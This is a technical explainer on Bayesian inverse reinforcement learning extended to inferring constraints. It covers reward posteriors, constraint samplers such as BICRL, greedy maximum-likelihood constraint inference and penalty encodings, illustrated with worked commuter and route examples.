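# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applied to constraints: which tools carry over and which break

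## Inferring rewards and inferring constraints: the two problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. In IRL, the engineer starts with demonstrations of good behaviour, usually by a human expert, and looks for a reward function that accounts for them. This helps when a reward function is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving, where few people could state exactly how they weigh competing aims.

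Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Researchers have used that distribution to bound how badly a policy might do, to plan cautiously and to decide what to ask the demonstrator next. A separate line of work takes the demonstrator's goal as given and infers constraints, the things the demonstrator will not do to reach it.

### Decision processes and feature counts

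Both problems use the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

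V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Much of the literature follows Abbeel and Ng in writing the reward as a weighted combination of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w is a list of weights. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this costs nothing in generality, since the features may themselves be complicated functions of the state. Put into the formula for value, it gives

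V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted sum of each feature.

A commuter can take two routes to work. The motorway takes 20 minutes and has one toll booth, while the back road takes 30 minutes and has none. With minutes and tolls as the features, and no discounting, the feature counts are (20, 1) and (30, 0). If each minute has weight −1 and each toll has weight −t, the values are −20 − t and −30, so the motorway is better whenever t is below 10. The counts don't depend on the weights, so we can compute them once and then evaluate both routes under any weights with a little arithmetic.

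### A distribution over rewards

An observer who sees the commuter on the back road learns something about t, but not its value, because every t above 10 explains the choice equally well. Brown and Niekum note that, in general, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the behaviour an observer sees, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and early methods then used a further criterion to choose one reward from that set.

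Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to the possible reward functions instead of choosing one. In their four-state example, the expert's action in state s₁ has some chance of leading to each of s₁, s₂ and s₃. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the expert's policy, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which state has it.

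Their model begins with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before any demonstration. It then needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward. For this they use the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a; R), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the form in which Brown and Niekum write it out, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability

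P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; R))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is a softmax: better actions are more likely, and worse ones remain possible. The confidence parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward and not exploring, and that the policy stays the same over time. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations D is then the product over its state–action pairs, and Bayes' theorem gives the reward posterior:

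P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

With β = 0.2, the commuter takes the back road on a given morning with probability 0.12 if t is 0, 0.5 if t is 10, 0.88 if t is 20 and 0.998 if t is 40. A few such mornings make low values of t implausible. A few dozen more would barely distinguish a toll cost of 40 from one of 400, so the posterior in that range depends mostly on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have almost no reward, and a Beta distribution for planning problems in which a few goal states have high reward.

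Because value is linear in the reward, some decisions require only the mean of this posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward also minimises the expected policy loss. A policy's loss under a given reward is the value of the best policy minus the policy's own value. If t is equally likely to be 4 or 24, its mean is 14, the motorway has an expected value of −34, and the commuter's imitator should take the back road. Estimating how bad that choice might turn out to be also requires the spread of the posterior, and for this Brown and Niekum use value at risk, a quantile of the loss.

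### Inferring what a demonstrator will not do

The commuter may avoid toll roads because the firm that owns the car forbids them, in which case no time saving would change the route. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most tasks combine a goal, which is usually easy to write as a reward, with prohibitions that are much harder to specify.

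Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem in a way that later work has built on. The learner starts with a model of the environment and a nominal reward, the part of the demonstrator's reward that is known in advance. It must infer a set C of state–action pairs that the demonstrator avoids. Their example is a generic model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit on a particular road rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². Legal and physical limits are represented in the same way. A constraint may remove a state, an action, or every state–action pair that has a certain feature.

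The nominal reward can be a generic aim, such as reaching the goal quickly, or it can be learned by ordinary IRL from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the field assumes this reward is known because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward removes part of the ambiguity. The assumption is strong, but without it, an observer who doesn't know the firm's rules cannot tell whether the commuter takes the back road because of those rules or because of a dislike of tolls.

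Scobee and Sastry's likelihood applies to whole trajectories, where Ramachandran and Amir's applies to single actions. If R(ξ) is the total nominal reward of a trajectory ξ, then

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ never enters C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all the trajectories that C still allows. The formula is exact only where actions have certain outcomes. Adding a constraint removes trajectories from Z(C), and this raises the probability of every trajectory that remains. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probable trajectories without touching any demonstration.

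With time as the nominal reward and β = 0.2 again, an unconstrained commuter takes the back road with probability 0.12, and a commuter who may not use the motorway always takes it. After three mornings on the back road, the constraint is about 590 times as likely as its absence. One morning on the motorway would reduce the constraint's likelihood to zero. The evidence is strong because the demonstrator gives up reward by taking the back road. If the motorway saved no time, the same three mornings would favour the constraint by only eight to one. A learner also cannot discover a ban on something the demonstrator had no reason to do. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, the algorithm never identified a ban on moving diagonally up and left.

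Even with the reward fixed, many constraint sets are consistent with the demonstrations. If the learner can choose any set, the one that forbids everything not demonstrated has the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stopping when the fit no longer improves by more than a threshold. They tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, with a nominal reward learned from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm located the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

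This procedure outputs a single set and doesn't show how close other candidate sets came to being chosen. Papadimitriou and colleagues' BICRL instead estimates a constraint posterior, which is a probability distribution over what is forbidden given the demonstrations and a prior.

### Hard and cumulative constraints

The firm's ban on toll roads is a hard constraint because a trajectory breaks it by entering the forbidden set even once. The requirement that a driver must not hit a pedestrian is also a hard constraint, since no number of uneventful journeys can offset a collision.

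A cumulative constraint, which the literature also calls a soft constraint, limits a running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within what the battery holds until it reaches a charger. In the usual formulation each step has a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, and the policy must satisfy

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ ε

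for some budget ε. The limit applies to an expectation, which makes it weaker than it may look. Suppose the battery holds 40 kWh, and a policy needs 30 kWh on nine trips out of ten and 80 kWh on the tenth. The average is 35, so the policy meets the constraint, and it strands the driver on one trip in ten.

This kind of constraint has the same mathematical form as value. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give this as one reason it is popular, since methods built for expected rewards carry over with little change. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, its expected total is again a product of weights and feature counts.

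### A sum against "at least once"

Anwar and colleagues treat a hard constraint as a budget of zero. When costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the policy never incurs any cost, so the two kinds of constraint agree at exactly zero. But a learner can seldom work at exactly zero, because random events may carry even a careful policy into a forbidden state, and a constraint posterior may give every available route some probability of being forbidden. The learner then needs the violation probability, the chance that the policy breaks the constraint at least once, which does not add up over steps the way expected cost does.

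Two policies can spend the same expected time in a forbidden zone but have different probabilities of entering it. Suppose one policy enters the zone on 10% of journeys and leaves after a single step, while the other enters on 1% of journeys and stays for ten steps. Both spend an expected 0.1 steps per journey in the zone, so without discounting they have the same feature count, and they either both satisfy or both violate any cumulative constraint on time in the zone. Their violation probabilities, however, are 10% and 1%. Discounting widens the gap between feature counts and violation probabilities. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted total, but it breaks a hard constraint just as much as a violation at step 1.

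Wachi and colleagues note that, by Boole's inequality, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A planner can therefore use this expected number as a conservative substitute for the probability, and researchers often do this because the exact problem is hard to solve. However, the planner may then reject policies that are safe enough. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Scobee and Sastry had to account for the same difference in their inference algorithm. The standard routine computes how often a feature occurs per trajectory, and they had to modify it to compute the proportion of trajectories in which the feature occurs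 at all.

For a single known forbidden set, ending each trajectory at its first forbidden step makes the expected number of forbidden steps equal the violation probability, because no trajectory can then contain more than one. But the modified model depends on the forbidden set, which is unknown in constraint inference. A learner with linear rewards can calculate μ(π) once and use it for every weight vector in the posterior, whereas with hard constraints it must generally repeat the calculation for each candidate set, or store whole simulated trajectories and check them against each set.

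The posterior mean is also no longer enough. Suppose a route uses two streets, and the posterior gives each a 10% chance of being closed to the driver. The expected number of forbidden streets on the route is 0.2, however the closures are related. But the probability of a violation is 10% if the same rule would close both streets, 19% if the closures are independent, and 20% if at most one street can be closed. Ramachandran and Amir's result that a learner can minimise expected loss using only the mean reward therefore has no direct counterpart here, because the learner also needs to know which prohibitions are likely to hold together.

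The tools that researchers have built around reward posteriors rely on additivity to different degrees:

- Posterior sampling draws candidate rewards by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes small changes and accepts them according to how well they explain the data. For constraints it must draw forbidden sets.
- The penalty encoding represents a constraint as a negative term in the reward wherever the constraint is broken, so that the total remains a sum.
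- Policy-loss bounds turn samples from the posterior into a statement about how much value a policy might forgo.
- Preference-based inference learns from comparisons between trajectories. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, apply it to constraints and avoid computing a new policy at each iteration.
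- Robust planning looks for a policy that does acceptably under many samples from the posterior at once.
- Query selection picks the next question or demonstration to request, and includes the decision to stop asking.

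## Sampling a posterior over constraints instead of rewards

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior only up to a constant. Finding the constant requires summing that product over every hypothesis, which is rarely feasible. Markov chain Monte Carlo works without the constant, because each decision to accept or reject a proposed change depends only on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which the constant cancels. Over a long run, the sampler visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

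### The reward sampler

The ratio is still expensive to compute. The likelihood of an action depends on the optimal Q-values, so the sampler needs the solution to a planning problem for every reward function it considers. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves work by carrying the best policy along from one reward function to the next. It treats the reward as a list of numbers, one per state, on a grid with spacing δ:

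1. Choose a random reward vector R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R′ on the grid at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R′. With the policy fixed, these are linear in the reward, so this step is cheap.
4. If some action now beats the one that π prescribes, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise keep π, which is still optimal.
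5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)), or else stay at R. Return to step 2.

Suppose the commuter has been observed taking the back road on one morning, and the sampler is at a toll cost of t = 12, with β = 0.2 and a uniform prior. It proposes t = 13. The back road is the better route at both values, so the sampler doesn't need to plan again. The likelihood rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and the sampler accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move, from 13 to 12, with probability 0.93. A step from 10.5 to 9.5 would make the motorway the better route, but the best achievable value would change only from −30 to −29.5. Ramachandran and Amir note that after such a small step the new optimal policy usually differs little from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

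Computation time also depends on how many steps the chain needs before its samples resemble the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, N states and rewards no larger than about 1/N, PolicyWalk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to get within an error ε of the posterior. The proof relies on the logarithm of the posterior staying close to a concave function, which has no separate peaks. They argue that the limit on reward size is harmless because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But if the confidence parameter β stays fixed, smaller rewards also flatten the likelihood, just as a less reliable demonstrator would. If β grows to compensate, the same bound becomes exponential in N. The theorem therefore covers demonstrations that carry limited total evidence.

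The sampler did well in experiments on randomly generated decision processes with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning just short of the optimum, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean came closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's earlier method, and the resulting policies lost less value. For a 16-state problem, a plot of the sampled rewards also looked similar to a plot of the rewards that had actually produced the same behaviour.

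### A posterior over three routes

With constraints, the sampler has to move among forbidden sets. If the problem is small enough, one can list all the sets and compute the posterior without sampling. Suppose a traveller can take route A, B or C, with returns of −2, −4 and −6. The routes pass through cells a, b and c respectively. Any combination of these cells may be forbidden, so there are eight possible forbidden sets, and the prior treats them as equally likely. The traveller picks a permitted route with probability proportional to exp(return), and an observer sees one trip, by route B.

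If nothing is forbidden, the probability of this trip is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.117. If only a is forbidden, the first term drops out of the sum and the probability rises to 0.881. If b is forbidden, the probability is 0, whatever else is forbidden.

| Forbidden cells | Likelihood of the trip by B | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| a | 0.881 | 0.416 |
| c | 0.119 | 0.056 |
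| a and c | 1 | 0.472 |
| any set with b | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rows that contain a gives a probability of 0.888 that a is forbidden. For c the probability is 0.529, barely above its prior of 0.5. A traveller free to use all three routes would choose C less than 2% of the time, so one trip that avoids C is almost no evidence that c is forbidden. Ten trips in a row by B would raise the probability for c to 0.78, because once A is ruled out, a traveller free to use C would choose it on about one trip in eight.

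The single most probable set is nevertheless {a, c}. A learner that keeps only this MAP estimate will treat c as forbidden, with no indication that there is almost no evidence for c. Ramachandran and Amir similarly warn that, for rewards, the MAP estimate represents a posterior with several peaks less well than the mean does.

The prior also matters a good deal. A uniform prior over subsets assumes that each cell is forbidden with probability one half, so in a grid of 81 cells the expected number of prohibitions is about 40 before any data are observed. If each cell instead has a prior probability of 0.1, the same trip gives posterior probabilities of 0.46 for a and 0.11 for c, and the most probable set is the empty one.

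### BICRL

With three candidate cells, the posterior can be computed exactly from eight likelihoods, one for each possible constraint set. With k cells there are 2^k sets, or about a million for 20 cells and about 2 × 10²⁴ for a 9-by-9 grid. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample from the posterior, using a method called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL).

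Liu and colleagues describe each BICRL sample as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every forbidden state, and a multiplier λ that sets how heavily a violation counts. The demonstrations may not determine the size of λ. For each candidate pair, the sampler solves the decision process under those constraints and computes the probability of the demonstrated actions. Papadimitriou and Brown's later work on preferences uses a simple proposal, which picks one feature at a time and either flips its zero or one or adds a small Gaussian change to its penalty. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal as PolicyWalk does.

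In the three-route example, a sampler that starts from the empty set and flips one cell at a time would accept a proposal to forbid a, because doing so raises the likelihood by a factor of 7.5. From {a}, it would reject any proposal to forbid b and accept any proposal to forbid c. From {a, c}, it would accept a proposal to drop c with probability 0.88 and a proposal to drop a with probability 0.12. The share of time it spends in each set approaches that set's posterior probability in the table. Averaging each cell's zeros and ones over the run gives its probability of being forbidden, which Liu and colleagues call the expected a posteriori estimate. Unlike these averages, the full list of samples shows which cells tend to be forbidden together.

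Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even isolated state–action pairs, from imperfect demonstrators, and in environments with random outcomes. They add that its posterior can be used for robust planning and for choosing what to ask next. Brown and Niekum note that Bayesian IRL can also learn from trajectory fragments and suboptimal demonstrations. It can do so because its likelihood is a product over single actions and allows for poor ones.

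Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and that this leads to safer policies. Computing a risk from the posterior also requires calibration. For example, of the cells given a 0.9 posterior probability of being forbidden, about nine in ten should actually be forbidden.

Liu and colleagues describe the method as a series of runs, each using the previous run's posterior as its prior. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if every run uses new demonstrations. If the runs reuse the same demonstrations, the learner counts the evidence several times and becomes too confident.

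### Why forbidden sets are harder to sample

Sampling constraint sets is hard because neighbouring sets need not have similar posterior probabilities, as neighbouring points in the reward sampler's grid do. The number of sets is not itself the obstacle, since the reward grid is also enormous and MCMC never needs to visit every set. With k cells, any set is at most k flips from any other.

Changing the reward of one state by δ changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a small step has a small effect. The effect of forbidding a cell has no such limit. In a town with a single bridge, a ban on the bridge cell can change the best action in every street that led to it. Policy iteration started from the old policy still gives the right answer, but it saves less computation because the old policy is now a poor starting point. Some flips still require little computation, since a new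 ban on a cell that the best policy never enters leaves that policy optimal. Even then, a likelihood that counts whole trajectories will change, because the ban removes some of the alternatives the demonstrator could have taken. Papadimitriou and Brown identify the need to optimise a new policy at every iteration as the main computational burden of most constraint-inference methods.

A sampler of rewards can also use the gradient of the posterior, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. This gradient exists for most weight vectors because the weights are real numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses it to propose long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents one such sampler, ValueWalk, which extends MCMC to continuous environments. ValueWalk still needs much more computation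 than approximate methods, but it does this work during learning, and choosing an action afterwards takes less than a millisecond. When constraints are a list of zeros and ones, the posterior has no gradient with respect to them, because each cell is either permitted or forbidden. A sampler of constraints can therefore use gradients for the size of the penalty but not for the choice of cells.

Hard constraints also give many sets a likelihood of exactly zero. Each cell that a demonstration passes through rules out half of the remaining sets. When the demonstrations are reliable, this helps because the sampler can leave every visited cell out of its proposals from the start. But if the demonstrator enters a forbidden cell even once, that constraint is permanently ruled out, however many other demonstrations respect it. Scobee and Sastry therefore require that no demonstration violates any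 constraint they hope to find. A finite penalty relaxes this requirement. If entering a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 5 in the three-route example, the set {b} gives the observed trip a likelihood of about 0.0009 instead of zero, and repeated avoidance of b on later trips could offset that low likelihood.

Random outcomes cause a related difficulty. A careful driver may skid into a forbidden cell, and a hard likelihood would then treat the cell as permitted. Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that such runs were removed from the data, and they adjust the transition probabilities to match. Liu and colleagues describe an approach by McPherson and colleagues that permits an action if its chance of leading into each forbidden state is below a threshold. The learner then has to infer the threshold as well as the set of forbidden states.

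Then there is the normaliser Z(C), the sum over permitted trajectories. The constant that MCMC avoids is the same for every hypothesis and cancels in the ratio. Z(C) depends on the forbidden set, so it doesn't cancel, and the sampler must compute it afresh for each proposal. Listing the trajectories would be hopeless in any large problem, but dynamic programming can do the sum in a single backward pass. Liu and colleagues give the recursion, here for a process with certain outcomes and no discounting:

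V(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s, a) + V(s′))

The sum includes only permitted actions, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. At the starting state, exp(V) equals Z(C). The recursion adds up all permitted actions at each step instead of taking the best one, as ordinary planning does, so a ban anywhere the traveller could have gone reduces Z(C).

A hard ban on a cell that no demonstration enters never lowers the likelihood, so a sampler with a uniform prior always accepts a proposal to add one. The sampler can get stuck when the prior favours small sets of bans, as it usually should. Suppose that the commuter's motorway has two segments, that a ban on either would close it, and that each ban has a prior probability of 1%. After ten mornings on the back road, it is nearly certain that at least one segment is forbidden, but the data cannot show which. If the sampler changes one ban at a time, it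 can only move from a ban on the first segment to a ban on the second through a state with both bans, which it accepts about once in 99 proposals, or a state with neither, which it accepts less than once in ten million. It may therefore keep the first ban for hundreds of steps. Swapping one ban for the other in a single move would solve the problem here, but the sampler's designer has to know which swaps to include.

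### Greedy search and what its guarantee covers

Scobee and Sastry's method avoids most of this computation by adding one constraint at a time. Let m be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would choose a trajectory that C forbids. Then Z(C) is 1 − m times its unconstrained value, and each demonstration that satisfies C becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. In the three-route example, forbidding a removes 87% of the probability and forbidding c removes 1.6%, so the search starts by forbidding a.

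One forward pass of the modified feature-counting routine ranks all the candidate constraints. The algorithm adds the best one, recomputes the demonstrator's expected behaviour and repeats. Adding three constraints takes a handful of passes, whereas a sampler may solve the problem thousands of times.

Choosing a fixed number of constraints to remove as much probability as possible is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. After i steps, the greedy approach is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best combination of i constraints could remove. This bound is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it falls towards 63% as i grows.

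The theorem guarantees a minimum for the probability removed, but this gives a much weaker guarantee on likelihood. Suppose the best pair of constraints removes 99% of the unconstrained probability, which makes each demonstration 100 times as likely. Under the theorem, a greedy pair could remove as little as 74%, which would make each demonstration only about 4 times as likely. Over ten demonstrations, the two pairs would differ in likelihood by a factor of roughly 10¹⁴. The theorem also does not imply that the chosen constraints are the true ones, since a false constraint may rule out the same trajectories as a true one.

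Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed trajectories, to decide whether another constraint improves the fit enough to keep. They prefer it to the probability of the data, which falls as demonstrations accumulate even when each one fits equally well. In their 9-by-9 grid, with 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then a state constraint, all correct. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many inferred constraints were wrong.

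In the three-route example, the threshold determines whether the search includes c. Forbidding a reduces the divergence from 2.14 to 0.13, and forbidding c as well removes the remaining 0.13. The search returns {a, c} at a threshold of 0.1 and {a} at 0.15. Neither output shows that the evidence barely changes the probability that c is forbidden from its prior value.

The same effect appears in real data from volunteers who walked around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry explain that the cells they marked already made the rest of the obstacle unlikely to be visited, so the remaining cells added little to the fit. Marking them too would have meant lowering the threshold and risking more false constraints. A posterior would leave these cells uncertain, which is more useful for a robot that might otherwise treat every unmarked cell as free.

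### Larger spaces

BICRL represents a constraint as one digit per state, so it needs a finite list of states. Liu and colleagues note that it has been tested mainly on discrete problems, and that extending it to continuous ones remains an open problem.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints separately within parts of the domain and then combines them into a global estimate. They report that it is accurate and efficient. It may help because dividing an 81-cell grid into nine blocks of nine cells leaves only 512 possible sets per block, or 4,608 in all. However, the division may lose information when one piece of evidence concerns several blocks. If the commuter's two motorway segments lie in different blocks, the data support "at least one of these is forbidden", but two separate local posteriors cannot represent that unless the combining step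 restores the link.

For continuous spaces, Liu and colleagues describe Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which replaces sampling with optimisation. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Here the number represents how permissible the action is in that state. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations likely, and an extra term in the objective keeps the Beta distributions close to a prior. Because permissibility is continuous, the learner can use gradients again instead of searching through constraint sets by changing one constraint at a time.

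VICRL loses part of the posterior in exchange, because it describes the uncertainty about each state–action pair with a separate Beta distribution and does not record which pairs are likely to be forbidden together. For the route through two doubtful streets, it would give a risk of 19%, as if the closures were independent, even if the demonstrations had shown that one rule covers both streets.

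## Treating a constraint as a penalty in the reward

Forbidden sets are hard to sample because a cell is either permitted or not. The penalty encoding replaces each ban with a number. The learner gives every cell i a penalty Pᵢ of zero or more and assumes that the demonstrator pursues the reward

R(s) = r(s) − Σᵢ Pᵢ · 1[s is in cell i]

where r is the nominal reward and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This is a linear reward with one known weight, on r, and one unknown weight for each cell. Feature counts work again, the posterior has a gradient, and no demonstration has a likelihood of zero. A reward sampler such as PolicyWalk can run on it with the nominal part held fixed. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, describe an early version by Glazier and colleagues, in which a learned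 negative reward makes violations less probable without ruling them out.

### From a constraint to a price

The encoding comes from the theory of constrained optimisation. Write J(π, f) for the expected discounted sum of f under policy π. A demonstrator with a cumulative constraint maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε. The method of Lagrange multipliers drops the limit and instead charges a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost above the budget, with a matching refund for each unit left unspent:

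J(π, r) − λ(J(π, c) − ε) = J(π, r − λc) + λε

The two sides are equal because value is linear in the reward. For a fixed λ, λε is constant, so the best policy solves an ordinary decision process with reward r − λc. The right multiplier minimizes the best achievable total. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem by which this minimum equals the value of the constrained problem. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs and at least one policy that stays strictly under budget (Slater's condition). A hard constraint fails the second requirement because its budget is zero and no policy can cost less than that. In a finite decision process, the equality still holds if some policy satisfies the constraint, because the constrained problem is a linear program in the expected number of visits to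 each state–action pair.

Two problems can have equal values but different optimal policies. For the commuter whose motorway saves ten minutes, a complete ban on tolls is equivalent to any price above 10, because the back road is then the only optimal route. If the firm instead allows one toll every two mornings on average, the best policy is to take the motorway half the time, for an average of −25, and the right multiplier is 10. But at that price the two routes score the same, so taking the motorway every morning is also optimal in the penalised problem, even though it breaks the firm's rule. The commuter would always take the motorway at a lower price and always take the back road at a higher one.

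A softmax commuter who has no budget, but dislikes a toll as much as ten minutes of driving, would also use the motorway on half of all mornings. An observer on this road therefore cannot tell a budget from a dislike of tolls. The two explanations predict different behaviour if roadworks add five minutes to the back road. With β = 0.2, the commuter who dislikes tolls would then use the motorway on 73% of mornings, while the one with a budget could still use it on only half.

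The penalty needed to enforce a hard constraint also depends on the environment. If a shortcut saves ten minutes and has a 1% chance of ending in a forbidden zone, a planner will take it unless the penalty exceeds 1,000 minutes. The penalised and constrained problems therefore have the same solution for given dynamics and nominal reward, with a multiplier chosen for that pair.

### Dropping the multiplier

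Methods for constraint inference often search for the cost function and the multiplier separately. The outer layer proposes a cost function c, the middle layer adjusts λ, and the inner layer trains a policy, which gives the problem

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where π_E is the expert's policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that λ and c appear only as a product. If the class of candidate cost functions is a convex cone, which means in particular that any positive multiple of a candidate is also a candidate, then λc is itself in the class and the middle layer is redundant. The proof takes two lines. Setting λ = 1 shows that the three-layer problem does at least as well as the two-layer one, and absorbing λ into c shows the reverse.

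Their theorem gives a stronger result when rewards and costs are both linear in one fixed set of features, the weights can take any value, and the set of policies is compact. In that case, any solution to ordinary IRL, run on the nominal reward plus an unknown term, also solves the constraint problem. But because the weights are unrestricted, costs can be negative, so a solution may account for the expert's behavior with bonuses along the chosen path instead of penalties elsewhere. BICRL's hypotheses, each a list of zeros and ones times a single penalty, fall outside this second result. For example, no single list and multiplier can represent a penalty of 5 on cell a and 2.5 on cell c, which is halfway between a penalty of 5 on a alone and a penalty of 5 on both.

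The theorem is about the best cost function, but a Bayesian learner needs the whole posterior. The first simplification still carries over, because a likelihood computed from r − λc also depends on λ and c only through their product. The learner can then place a prior on λc directly, but it still has to choose that prior.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the shortcut on five simulated robots, with constraints that mostly limited how far the robot could move along one axis. They compared it with a maximum-entropy method, derived from the work of Anwar and colleagues, that keeps the multiplier. They measured the share of episodes with a violation and the reward earned before the first violation. Even plain IRL had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy method, and the difference was significant on three of four summary statistics. The full version added a term that pushes costs on the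 expert's path towards zero, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. It also earned significantly more reward on all four statistics, and most of the gain came from the term that pushes costs towards zero.

The two methods differed in their underlying reinforcement learning algorithms as well as in how they treated the multiplier. When the researchers rebuilt the older method on their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied considerably between runs. The researchers conclude that IRL can compete with the three-layer methods, but they do not claim that it is always better. They did not test VICRL, the variational Bayesian method, so the experiments do not measure posterior quality.

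### How large is the penalty?

In the three-route example, suppose that only cell a carries a penalty P. Route A then has a return of −2 − P, and the probability of the observed trip by route B is

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻²⁻ᴾ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶)

| Penalty P on cell a | Likelihood of the trip by B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.8805 |
| no limit | 0.8808 |

The trip is good evidence against a penalty near zero, but it barely helps to distinguish between penalties above 10. An observer would need about 7,800 trips, all avoiding route A, before an infinite penalty became ten times as likely as a penalty of 10. For a penalty of 20, the observer would need about 170 million.

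Because the likelihood levels off at 0.8808 as the penalty P grows, a flat prior over all positive penalties gives no valid posterior. The area under likelihood times prior is infinite, so it cannot be normalized. A sampler would accept nearly every small change to P above 10 and drift without settling. Cutting the prior off at some maximum makes the posterior proper, but the answer then depends on the maximum chosen. After one trip, the posterior mean is 51 with a uniform prior from 0 to 100, and 501 with a uniform prior from 0 to 1,000.

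Reward inference also has an undetermined scale, but the learner can simply fix the length of the weight vector w at 1 and infer only its direction. A uniform prior over directions is proper because the set of possible directions is bounded, and the confidence parameter β takes the role of the scale.

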